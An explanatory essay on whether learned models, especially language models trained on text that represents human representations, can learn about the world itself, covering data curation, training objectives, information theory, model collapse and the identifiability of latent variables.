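# Nested representations of reality: whether learned models can access the world beyond their training data

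## What does it mean to learn from a representation of a representation?

A learned model is a computer program fitted to examples rather than written out rule by rule. Its developers choose a general mathematical form with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a computer adjusts them until the program fits a large collection of examples. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, fits text. Other learned models fit photographs, video or readings from scientific instruments. All these examples are records of the world made by people and instruments, and the program receives only the records. Engineers now ask what such a program can learn about the world beyond those records, much as philosophers have asked what human beings can know of the world for some 2,400 years.

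The world state, W, is the set of facts that produced the data, whether or not anyone recorded them. An observation, X, is what a sensor, a writer or a file records of the world state. A representation, Z, is an internal encoding that a system computes from its observations. This definition leaves open whether the encoding is about anything. A latent variable is a quantity that affects the observations but does not appear in them.

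Suppose snow falls in Oslo. W includes every flake and the air temperature at every height. X might be the sentence "It is snowing in Oslo", and Z the numbers that a language model computes from that sentence. The air temperature a few hundred metres above the roofs is latent, because it determined whether snow or rain fell but the sentence does not mention it. Z is two steps removed from the snow, because it encodes a sentence that came from a person's own representation of what they saw.

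### From a snowfall to a vector

A woman in Oslo looks out of her window at falling snow and sees one street, from one side, for a few seconds. A weather station across the city records the depth of the same snowfall in centimetres, at a fixed hour and at one spot. The station's figure is easier to compare with last year's than her impression would be, but it omits how the street looked, and the wind may have blown half the snow off the measuring board.

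When someone watching snow fall writes "It is snowing in Oslo", she leaves out nearly everything she saw. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) puts the input from the human senses at about a billion bits per second and the output of speech, across 17 languages, at about 39 bits per second. It compares a word to an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share, with readers supplying the content from their own experience. The copies of the codebook differ, so a skier and a bus driver presumably understand "snow" differently. In one study the paper cites, 100 people had between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings among them for a common noun such as "penguin", and each person assumed that the others shared theirs.

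She might also not have written at all. People tend to leave the obvious unsaid, which researchers call reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that texts mention an object's colour less often when it has one typical colour than when it comes in several. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats an older example that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common. Similarly, people in Oslo are less likely to write about snow in January than about snow in June.

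Her sentence goes onto a web page with a headline, a date and advertising, and other sites copy it. Elsewhere on the web, a novelist uses sentences of the same form to describe snow falling in Oslo on a day when none fell.

Developers filter and reweight web pages before training on them, which affects what a model can learn about the snow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step of this process for a family of language models. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with a cutoff of 31 December 2024. Filters for spam, length, odd symbols, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion. Only English pages were kept, so this step would have removed a Norwegian report of the snow, which would probably have been the best one. Removing exact copies, near copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion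 documents. If fifty newspapers had printed the same agency story, this step would have removed the evidence that they all thought it worth printing. The developers then raised the share of science, mathematics and software, and repeated the pages that a classifier had scored highest, up to seven times. How often snow appears in the final mix therefore depends on the weather, on what people chose to write about, and on which pages helped small trial models do well on tests.

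Filtering is most likely to remove the records closest to the instruments. From their separate collection of academic PDFs, Ettinger and colleagues dropped documents that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. This rule would remove a meteorological yearbook but keep an essay about winter. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) thin out web pages that share a template and differ only in a few values, along with pages that a crawler fetched again later with minor updates. Both are sensible ways to save computing time, but a daily weather page fits both descriptions, and the few values that differ are the observation.

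Language models now write some of the text that other models train on. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports training on 20.7 trillion tokens, including a large amount of this synthetic text. If a synthetic passage mentions snow in Oslo, that information has already passed through one model before the next model learns from it.

A tokenizer cuts the surviving text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. No information is lost, since a program can turn the numbers back into the same text, but the model receives only the numbers, not the letters. For each number, it looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector for "Oslo" starts out the same in a weather report and in a crime novel.

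Each layer of the model revises the vector at each position using the vectors at earlier positions, and a large model has dozens of layers. After several layers, the vector at "Oslo" may reflect that the passage is a report, that the month is January and that the speaker lives there. No layer adds a new fact about this particular snowfall. Whatever the layers add comes from the model's parameters, and so from other texts. If the model fills in late trams and salted pavements, it does so because other people once wrote about them.

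### How developers train a language model

Developers set the parameters by having the model predict text. In this first phase, pretraining, the computer feeds the model a passage up to some point, and the model assigns a probability to every token in its list as the next one. The passage itself supplies the answer. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

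$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, a piece of text and so a small part of what X denotes above, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. If a passage contains "Snow fell in Oslo this morning" and the model gives "morning" a probability of 0.1 based on the preceding words, it scores the natural logarithm of 0.1, about −2.3, for that token. At a probability of 0.5, it would score about −0.7. After each batch of passages, an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised the score, and training repeats this over trillions of tokens. *RLP* (2025) traces the idea to Claude Shannon's 1951 work on predicting English text and says it is still the standard objective.

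The score depends only on the text. If the word in the passage is "evening" but the snow actually fell in the morning, "evening" is still the right answer. Facts about the world help only insofar as they help predict the wording, but they help considerably with that. A model whose parameters reflect that snow closes runways will better predict what follows "Snow fell all night, so the airport".

Later training changes what counts as success. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people first wrote model answers for the program to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of its own answers to the same request, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score $r$. In the usual form of this method, the reward model's probability that people prefer answer A to answer B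 is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

and training raises that probability for the choices people really made. The developers then adjusted the language model to produce answers with high scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the environment in such training as "partly social", which seems right. A rater in another country can say whether an answer about Oslo's weather is clear and plausible. Unless she looks it up, she is not rating it against the snow.

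Human raters have since become optional. For one stage of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues treated a large model's answers as preferred and a much smaller model's answers as rejected, reasoning that a model learns more from a consistent gap in quality than from the quality of either answer.

Training on tasks differs from the earlier stages because something besides the wording counts. The developers pose a problem, the model writes an attempt, and a checking program returns a reward. In Olmo 3, the checker for mathematics compares the result with a reference answer, and the checker for code runs the program on test cases. Code that crashes earns nothing, however much it resembles good code. These checks are limited because someone still has to write the reference answers and tests, and no stage of the training compared a claim about a place such as Oslo with the place itself. For open-ended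 conversation, the checker was another language model that gave scores between 0 and 1.

### Plato's cave and a deeper one

The usual image for this problem is the cave in Plato's *Republic*, from the fourth century BCE. Socrates describes people chained since childhood so that they can see only a wall. Behind them, other people carry stone and wooden figures of people and animals in front of a fire, and the prisoners see only the shadows of these figures. They name the shadows and give prizes to whoever best remembers which shadows usually follow which, and so best guesses what comes next. Pretraining similarly rewards a model for predicting what comes next. The shadows are already representations of representations, because the figures that cast them are themselves likenesses. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, Socrates says that truth for the prisoners would be "literally nothing but the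 shadows of the images".

In his 2023 essay *The Cave Allegory Revisited*, Jan Kulveit, a researcher with the ACS research group, places GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, one level further from reality than people. Human beings sit in Plato's cave and watch the shadows, while GPT is a blind oracle in a second, deeper cave. It hears the people in the first cave talking and always tries to predict the next syllable. Kulveit finds it remarkable that the oracle still learns a lot about the world outside both caves. His explanation is that a model of that world helps to predict the talk. The oracle also learns about the talkers, who are closer to it than the things they talk about.

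The oracle has only the words of people in the first cave, which creates two difficulties. Those people talk about Middle Earth as well as about shadows, and they can tell the two apart because they never see a dragon on the wall. The oracle can't see the wall, so it must often stay uncertain whether a speaker is describing anything real. It also has to work out from the words alone who is speaking, such as a child telling a fairy tale or a chief executive addressing the staff. Kulveit thinks ChatGPT eased the second problem by fixing the scene in advance as a conversation with a helpful assistant, but he argues that the oracle is still only guessing what such an assistant would say. This description fits a model fresh from pretraining well, but it fits less well once developers have rewarded the model for code that runs, because the training then also depends on whether the code works.

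Kulveit's last point was that the oracle need not stay where it is. He expected systems that would see the shadows directly or even act in the world, and that would have more reason to work out what is real. A commenter on the essay took up the point about acting and argued that people, unlike Plato's prisoners, can act on what they perceive and see what happens.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained a single network on text, captioned images, video, and video in which a written action precedes the resulting view. The paper also uses Plato's cave, calling text "a lossy compression of reality" and the visual world a signal from "outside the cave". But Plato likened the prison to the world of sight, which puts the visual world inside the cave. The video is also a representation, since somebody chose where to point the camera and the network receives one frame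 per second, at 224 by 224 pixels. Its advantage over text is that nobody had to put the scene into words first.

### Five meanings of access

Whether a model that learns from a representation of a representation has "access to the world" depends on which of at least five meanings one has in mind. A system can have access in any one of these senses while lacking it in another.

The weakest sense concerns only the data, which carry information about the world if a different world state would have left different records. A model trained on the data may still not learn that information. Xie and Alanwar tested this with a program that steers a robot using camera images and a written instruction. They added a visual tag identifying the task to every training frame, but the program never learned to use it because the instruction was already enough to fit the data.

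A model may instead recover the information in a form it can use, but this alone does not let it predict what an action would do. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When researchers from Harvard and MIT randomly blocked 1% of the streets, its performance collapsed. It had the information it needed for ordinary trips but could not work out what closing a street would change. Some researchers reserve the term "world model" for systems that can predict the effects of actions.

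A system's ability to predict the effects of actions does not determine what its internal states are about. A game designer might invent a town whose streets happen to match those of a real Norwegian town the designer has never heard of. A route planner trained on the game would correctly predict how closing a bridge in the real town would affect traffic there. Its map would still be a map of the invented town, because nothing connects the map to the real one.

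People can also refer to something while knowing almost nothing that would distinguish it from other things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that a speaker who cannot tell an elm from a beech still means elms by "elm", because other people in the community can tell them apart. Whether a language model can borrow reference from the community in this way is disputed.

The remaining sense is checking, which means comparing what the system holds with something outside its training data. A ten-line script that reads the Oslo weather station every hour can check the sentence "It is snowing in Oslo" without any understanding of snow. A language model trained on web pages up to the end of 2024 may have absorbed a great deal about Norwegian winters, but it cannot find out whether snow is falling in Oslo this morning until someone connects it to the station.

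## How much of the world survives being represented several times?

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives a way to count what each stage between the snowfall and the vector loses. Its measure for this purpose is mutual information: how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. For a world state W and an observation X,

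$$I(W;X)=\sum_{w,x} p(w,x)\,\log_2\frac{p(w,x)}{p(w)\,p(x)}$$

Here $p(w,x)$ is the probability that $w$ and $x$ occur together, and $p(w)\,p(x)$ is what that probability would be if they were independent. In that case every logarithm is zero, and so is the mutual information. If snow and no snow are equally likely in Oslo and a report is always right, the report carries one bit. Mutual information measures dependence rather than truth, so a report that is always wrong also carries one bit, since a reader who knows this can reverse it.

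### The data processing inequality

If a system computes a representation Z from X alone, then

$$I(W;Z)\le I(W;X)$$

The proof counts the information that X and Z jointly carry about W in two different orders:

$$I(W;X)+I(W;Z\mid X)=I(W;Z)+I(W;X\mid Z)$$

The bar means "for someone who already knows". The second term on the left is zero because Z depends only on X, and perhaps on randomness unrelated to W, so Z adds no information about W for someone who knows X. The second term on the right can't be negative. Removing both leaves the inequality. *Beyond Blackwell* (Van Rooyen, 2026) gives an argument that needs no probabilities. Anyone who has the original can add the noise themselves and then act as the holder of the noisy copy would, so having the original is never worse.

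A language model's vectors for a sentence depend on the model's parameters, and therefore on its training texts, rather than on the sentence alone. If one of those texts described the same snowfall, the vectors can carry more information about the snowfall than the sentence does. The inequality still holds, but X must then include the whole training set.

Later stages can also add new material. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) points out that a noisy channel creates information, but none of it is about anything earlier in the chain. A novelist who invents a blizzard makes the text less predictable but adds no information about the actual weather.

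### Three stages and twenty-five reports

Suppose there is a 50% chance that it snowed, and the answer to whether it did passes from a witness to a reporter to a website. Each independently reverses the answer 10% of the time. After two stages, the answer is wrong if exactly one made a mistake, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An answer with an error rate of $e$ retains $1+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ bits of information about whether it snowed.

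| Stages | Chance that the answer is wrong | Information left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 bits |
| 3 | 24.4% | 0.20 bits |
| 10 | 44.6% | 0.01 bits |

A reader with one three-stage report is therefore wrong almost a quarter of the time. If she instead has 25 such reports, each from a different witness through a different reporter and website, she can believe the majority. She is then wrong only if at least 13 reports are wrong, which happens about 0.3% of the time. She does far better than someone who heard directly from a single witness, even though she is two stages further from the snow. This is consistent with the inequality because the 25 witnesses made 25 observations.

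The result changes if all 25 reports come from the same witness. The vote then recovers what the witness said almost perfectly, but the reader is still wrong about 10% of the time because the witness is wrong that often. More reports would not lower that figure. Fifty newspapers that print the same agency story are closer to this case, so a developer who deletes the copies loses little evidence about the weather itself.

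Votes are also useless against omission. A stage that gets the answer backwards half the time leaves zero bits, and so does one that drops the subject. If every witness mentions the snow and none mentions its depth, more reports of the same kind will not reveal how deep it was. The number of stages thus matters less than whether a fact drops out of every chain, and whether the errors in different chains are independent. (Even plentiful information may fit several different worlds, which is a separate problem.)

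### Information that a learner can use

Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans because such an observer could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to anyone else.

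Xu and colleagues therefore begin with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer is able to use. Each predictor turns an observation into probabilities for W, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(W\mid X)$ be the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the set achieves when it sees X, and $H_{\mathcal V}(W)$ the lowest without X. Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the difference:

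$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to W)=H_{\mathcal V}(W)-H_{\mathcal V}(W\mid X)$$

Usable information equals mutual information when the set contains every possible predictor, but with a smaller set, computation can increase it. Suppose someone sends two letters, each A or B, and matching letters mean snow. The pair carries one bit about whether it is snowing. An observer who can use only one letter gets zero usable bits, because that letter is equally likely to be A or B on both snowy and dry days. A program that compares the letters and writes "same" or "different" raises the usable information to one bit, while the mutual information stays at one bit.

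The layers of a neural network can make information easier to use, so a representation can be more useful than the data it came from. They can also make information harder to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may contain a lot of information about a fact but encode it in such a tangled form that little of it is usable.

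A shortage of examples has much the same effect as a shortage of computing power. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, studied a classifier that sorts points into two overlapping clouds after estimating the centre of each from examples. They proved that some processing of the points beforehand helps with any finite number of examples, although none can help with unlimited examples. Their method projects the points into fewer dimensions while keeping the clouds equally far apart, which discards noise but no useful signal. With ten examples per cloud, 10,000 dimensions and a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, their formula gives an error of about 43%. Projecting to 100 dimensions first cuts it to about 10%, compared with 2.3% for a classifier that knows the true centres. They show that a program can learn the right projection from examples without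 labels, so part of the gain comes from additional data.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure how much structure a limited learner can extract from data. Among all programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$, they pick the one that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to write down the data with the program's help. For the winning program, the first term is the "epiplexity" of the data, and the second measures whatever still looks random to a learner with that much time.

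One test of the idea used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off and change in steps depending on their own state and their two neighbours' states. Language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. They learned the task quickly under one rule, because there was little to learn, and made no progress under a second. Under a third, they kept improving with more computing power, and the epiplexity was high. Each rule takes only eight bits to write down, and in Shannon's terms the final row contains no new information for someone who knows the rule and the starting row.

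Finzi and colleagues describe this as creating information by computation, and they put AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself with no human games to learn from, in the same category. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the rules of chess already determine which moves are best, and AlphaZero's training made some of that information usable. But a model couldn't work out last January's snow in Oslo from rules without some record of the weather. Epiplexity also counts structure of every kind, so an elaborate fantasy world could presumably score as well as an accurate atlas.

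### Models trained on the output of models

When one model trains on text that another model wrote, the chain of representations gets longer. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the danger with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times and happens not to roll a 2, which has a probability of about 16%. If they reweight the die to match those ten rolls, it will never show a 2 again. Rare outcomes are the most likely to vanish this way because a sample is most likely to miss them.

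Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, used the term "model collapse" for the degradation that occurs when models learn from earlier models' output. Early on, a model loses the rare cases. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. Finite samples are the main cause, but errors also arise when a model is too simple for the data or the training method fits the data badly. For simple distributions, they proved that variety eventually falls to zero if each generation learns only from a fixed-size sample of the previous generation's output.

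Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and Wikipedia articles. They trained the model further on the articles, had it continue each 64-token block with another 64 tokens, and trained the next generation on the results. They scored the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Later generations that saw no original text still learned part of the task but performed worse, with a loss the paper gives as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor. In one example, the ninth generation continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

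The better-known first result depends on discarding the original data, which developers have little reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. At each generation, they either replaced the old data with newly generated text or added the new text to it. Error on held-out stories rose when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated. More data alone did not explain the difference, since an equally large but wholly synthetic dataset still made the models worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows that a chain of models can preserve its starting data, whatever that data is. Accumulation worked less well for images of faces, where the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses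 disappeared.

They also proved a version of the result for linear models. If each generation's data replace the earlier data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate instead, the $i$-th generation adds error in proportion to $1/i^2$, because its data make up a smaller share of the total. The total error then stays bounded, since the sum $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$ converges to about 1.64.

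However, *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts a 2024 proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with the finding that error stays bounded, because a bounded error can also stop falling. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. *Position* (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found at least eight definitions of model collapse, some of them conflicting. The disagreement is also partly mathematical, because the results depend on what is assumed. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) found that under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. Without some of those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast even if all the original data stays in the training set. Keeping the original data is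 therefore a good precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid collapse.

How people select synthetic text matters too. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) repeated the OPT-125m experiment over ten generations, without human text in the prompts. Keeping the samples that the model rated most likely caused collapse, but keeping a random half did not. Shumailov and colleagues had generated their text by searching for likely continuations, which may explain some of their results. In a second experiment, small models trained from scratch on Darwin's prose and then on their own output retained 4% of their initial coverage of rare words after six generations. With 30% fresh human text at each generation, coverage levelled off at 41% of its initial level.

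Synthetic text can nonetheless be useful. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters. Models with large data budgets reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster when a third of their training text was web pages rephrased by another model and the rest was ordinary web text. Training only on rephrased text gave no speed-up, and training only on textbooks that a model had written from scratch gave notably worse results than training on web text. This is roughly what one would expect from the inequality. A rephrased page can keep what its human author knew in a form that is easier to learn from, whereas a textbook written from a few keywords contains only what the generating model had already learned. The experiments covered only one round, so they don't show what happens after ten.

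In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages and estimated that by August 2026, 24% of crawlable pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Such a site may be the only public record of the business's prices and opening hours. The percentage doesn't measure lost information, because an owner who has AI edit the wording can still supply the right facts. Developers can also keep the crawls they made before 2022, but they need newer pages for information about the winter of 2026. If the same few models wrote many of those pages, 25 pages that agree may provide no more evidence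 than one.

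## When do data determine the world that produced them?

Even a complete and accurate record can fit more than one world. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) give the example of a simulated coin in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. A program draws a number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. It prints "heads" if the number is above zero and "tails" otherwise. Heads comes up about 69% of the time whether the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, or the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 20. Someone who sees only the printed results can learn the ratio $\mu/\sigma$ as precisely as they like, but they can't learn $\mu$ or $\sigma$ itself, however many tosses they see.

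To put this exactly, take a set of candidate worlds, each with parameters $\theta$ that give the observations X a probability distribution $P_\theta$. The candidates are identifiable if

$$P_{\theta_1}(X)=P_{\theta_2}(X)\ \Rightarrow\ \theta_1=\theta_2$$

so that no two of them produce the same distribution of data. Identifiability is a property of the set of candidates, whatever method someone uses to fit them, and it concerns what unlimited data would settle. It also depends on what one has ruled out in advance. If the person watching the coin somehow knows that $\sigma$ is 1, the tosses do determine $\mu$.

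This definition is usually too strict. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) describe a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. One model of the table stores the red block's position in slot 1 and the blue block's in slot 2, and another does the reverse. If the second model also swaps which slot each action affects, both models make the same predictions and choose the same actions, yet the strict definition counts them as different. Kori and Russo therefore call strict identifiability "rarely the right target". The usual remedy is to declare some differences harmless, write $\theta_1\sim\theta_2$ for candidates that differ only in those ways, and require

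$$P_{\theta_1}(X)=P_{\theta_2}(X)\ \Rightarrow\ \theta_1\sim\theta_2$$

Which differences are harmless depends on the use. It rarely matters whether a model stores temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, because converting between them is easy. A model that stores only mixtures of temperature and wind speed may forecast just as well, but it is harder to use for deciding whether to salt a road, which depends on the temperature.

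### A rotation that leaves no trace

In the simplest case, data fail to determine the world because two world states produce the same observation. People write "It is snowing in Oslo" at both −1 °C and −8 °C, so even a reader who knows everything about how people in Oslo write can at best infer from that sentence how probable each temperature is.

The rotation problem is stranger, because it can arise when every single observation is complete. Let $s_1$ be how far the temperature departs from normal for the season and $s_2$ how far the wind speed does. Suppose the two are independent and Gaussian, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their joint density is

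$$p(s_1,s_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now turn the axes by any angle $\varphi$:

$$s_1'=s_1\cos\varphi-s_2\sin\varphi,\qquad s_2'=s_1\sin\varphi+s_2\cos\varphi$$

Each new variable has variance $\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi=1$. Their covariance is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi-\sin\varphi\cos\varphi=0$, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. The new pair therefore has the same distribution as the old one.

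Suppose two instruments each respond to both temperature and wind, so that their readings are $X=As$ for some unknown 2 × 2 matrix $A$. If $R$ is the rotation, then $X=(AR^{-1})(Rs)$ describes the same readings equally well. With a 45° rotation, an analyst would conclude that the weather varies along one axis from "cold and windy" to "warm and calm" and along another from "cold and calm" to "warm and windy". No amount of data would show that temperature and wind were the better choice. The readings fix three numbers, two variances and a covariance, but $A$ has four entries, so the angle of rotation remains undetermined.

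This failure depends on the variables following a bell curve. If temperature and wind were each spread evenly between two limits, the points would fill a square, and rotating it by 45° would produce a diamond. The new variables would not be independent, because a point at the far right of the diamond must be near the middle vertically. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence to separate mixed signals. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, a mixture of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than the original variables, so a program can find the originals by searching for the least Gaussian combinations. For linear mixtures of non-Gaussian variables, this recovers the originals except for their order, sign and scale.

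### Why independence is not enough

Cameras and writers do not mix the facts linearly, and the method fails without linearity. Georges Darmois gave the reason in 1952. For any two measured quantities, the first quantity, or any function of the two, can serve as one "component". The other component is the percentile of the second quantity among cases that share the same value of the first component. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever that value is, so the two components are independent. Since this works for almost any choice of first component, independence does not identify the true components.

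*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a theorem about neural networks. In a disentangled representation, each learned number tracks a single factor of variation, such as an object's position or colour. The theorem is that, for two or more independent latent variables with any density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations make every new variable depend on every old one but leave the joint distribution unchanged.

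The proof reuses the rotation. It converts each latent variable to its percentile and the percentiles to Gaussian values, applies a rotation or reflection that mixes all of them, and then undoes the two conversions. The new variables have the same distribution as the originals, whether or not that distribution is Gaussian, but each is a blend of all the originals. A world built from these blends, with a camera that first unblends them, produces exactly the same images. A representation that is disentangled for one of these worlds must be entangled for the other, and the images alone give a learner no basis for choosing between them.

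Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of mostly synthetic images. The random starting point and the settings affected how well the models disentangled the factors more than the method did. They found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors. They tested only one network design, so these results are weaker evidence than the theorem.

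The theorem is about arbitrary worlds, however. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that it does not account for any structure that real sources of data may have, and that some models may naturally favour the true variables over the blends. To recover the true variables this way, the learner needs an inductive bias (a preference for some patterns over others) that matches the world.

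### What time and changing conditions add

The theorem also assumes that the observations are unordered, but their order in time helps identify the latent variables. If temperature and wind are independent, then today's temperature is independent of today's wind, yesterday's wind and last week's wind. A false blend of the two variables has to pass all these independence tests at once. Hyvärinen and colleagues report that time order makes the latent variables identifiable, up to a stretching of each one's scale, if each depends strongly enough on its own past and is sufficiently non-Gaussian. The key assumption is that no variable's past affects another variable.

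Changing conditions help in another way. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016), by Hyvärinen and Morioka, divides a recording into periods and trains a network to tell which period each observation came from. Suppose that a street camera runs for a year, and that in month $t$ each latent variable has a log density of $b_i(s_i)+\lambda_{t,i}\,q_i(s_i)$, up to a constant, where only $\lambda$ changes between months. The log density of an image also contains an awkward term for how the camera stretches and squeezes the space of possible scenes. Subtracting month 0 from month $t$ removes it:

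$$\log p_t(X)-\log p_0(X)=\sum_i(\lambda_{t,i}-\lambda_{0,i})\,q_i(s_i)+\text{constant}$$

Each further month adds a linear equation in the same unknowns $q_i(s_i)$. If there are more months than variables and the months differ in enough ways, the equations determine the $q_i(s_i)$ up to a linear mixture, which ordinary ICA can then undo. If the months differ only in how variable the weather is, $q_i(s_i)$ is a square, so the analyst learns how unusual the temperature was but not whether it was warm or cold.

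The stretching term cancels only because the camera stays the same while the weather changes. If the city installs a different camera in March, the subtraction no longer removes that term.

The label $t$ in this argument can be a time, a country, a hospital patient or an experimental condition. Statisticians call this kind of extra observation an auxiliary variable. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, train a network to distinguish observations with their real labels from observations with random ones. Their method requires that the latent variables be independent once the label is known, and that their distributions change enough from label to label.

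Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) show in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that 11 suitably different labels are enough to separate five latent variables whose means and variances both change with the label. If the variables are Gaussian and only their means change, no number of labels can separate them, because a rotated version of the variables fits the data equally well. In a simulation with five variables and 40 labelled periods, the method's estimates had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true variables, while three similar methods that didn't use the labels failed.

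Using data from several environments, such as different countries or experimental conditions, is a case of the same idea. The environments have to change the latent variables without changing how those variables produce the data. It is doubtful that text meets this condition, because a change of country usually changes not only latent variables such as the weather but also the language used to describe them.

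### LeJEPA and the Gaussian world

Most video has no labels, but consecutive frames form pairs of related observations. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns from such pairs by giving both members similar representations. It could do this trivially by giving every image the same representation. LeJEPA, a version by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun, prevents this by pushing the representations towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction.

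Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved when this recovers the latent variables. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the latent variables behind two related observations, and $h(s)$ the representation that the network computes from the observation that $s$ produced. LeJEPA, in idealised form, solves

$$\min_h\ \mathbb{E}\,\|h(s')-h(s)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(s)\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

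They assume that the latent variables are independent and evolve separately, that both views have the same distribution, and that each variable changes by a fixed rule plus independent noise. In the Gaussian case, the change from one view to the next is

$$s'=\rho s+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between views. The theorem says that the best possible representation is then $h(s)=Qs$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. Every nonlinear distortion has gone.

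The proof uses Hermite polynomials, a standard family of functions, to split each coordinate of the representation into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. A part of degree $d$ has a correlation of $\rho^d$ between the two views. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic part and about 0.73 for the cubic part. A coordinate whose variance is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.882, which is lower than the 0.9 of a purely linear one. Bringing the pairs as close together as possible therefore forces every coordinate to be linear.

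Conversely, among worlds that meet the three assumptions, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee. With any other distribution, the most predictable function of a latent variable still increases with the variable, but along a curve. The representation would then put days in the right order from cold to warm but get the spacing wrong. Klindt and colleagues verified the proofs with Lean, a computer proof checker, assuming some standard background results.

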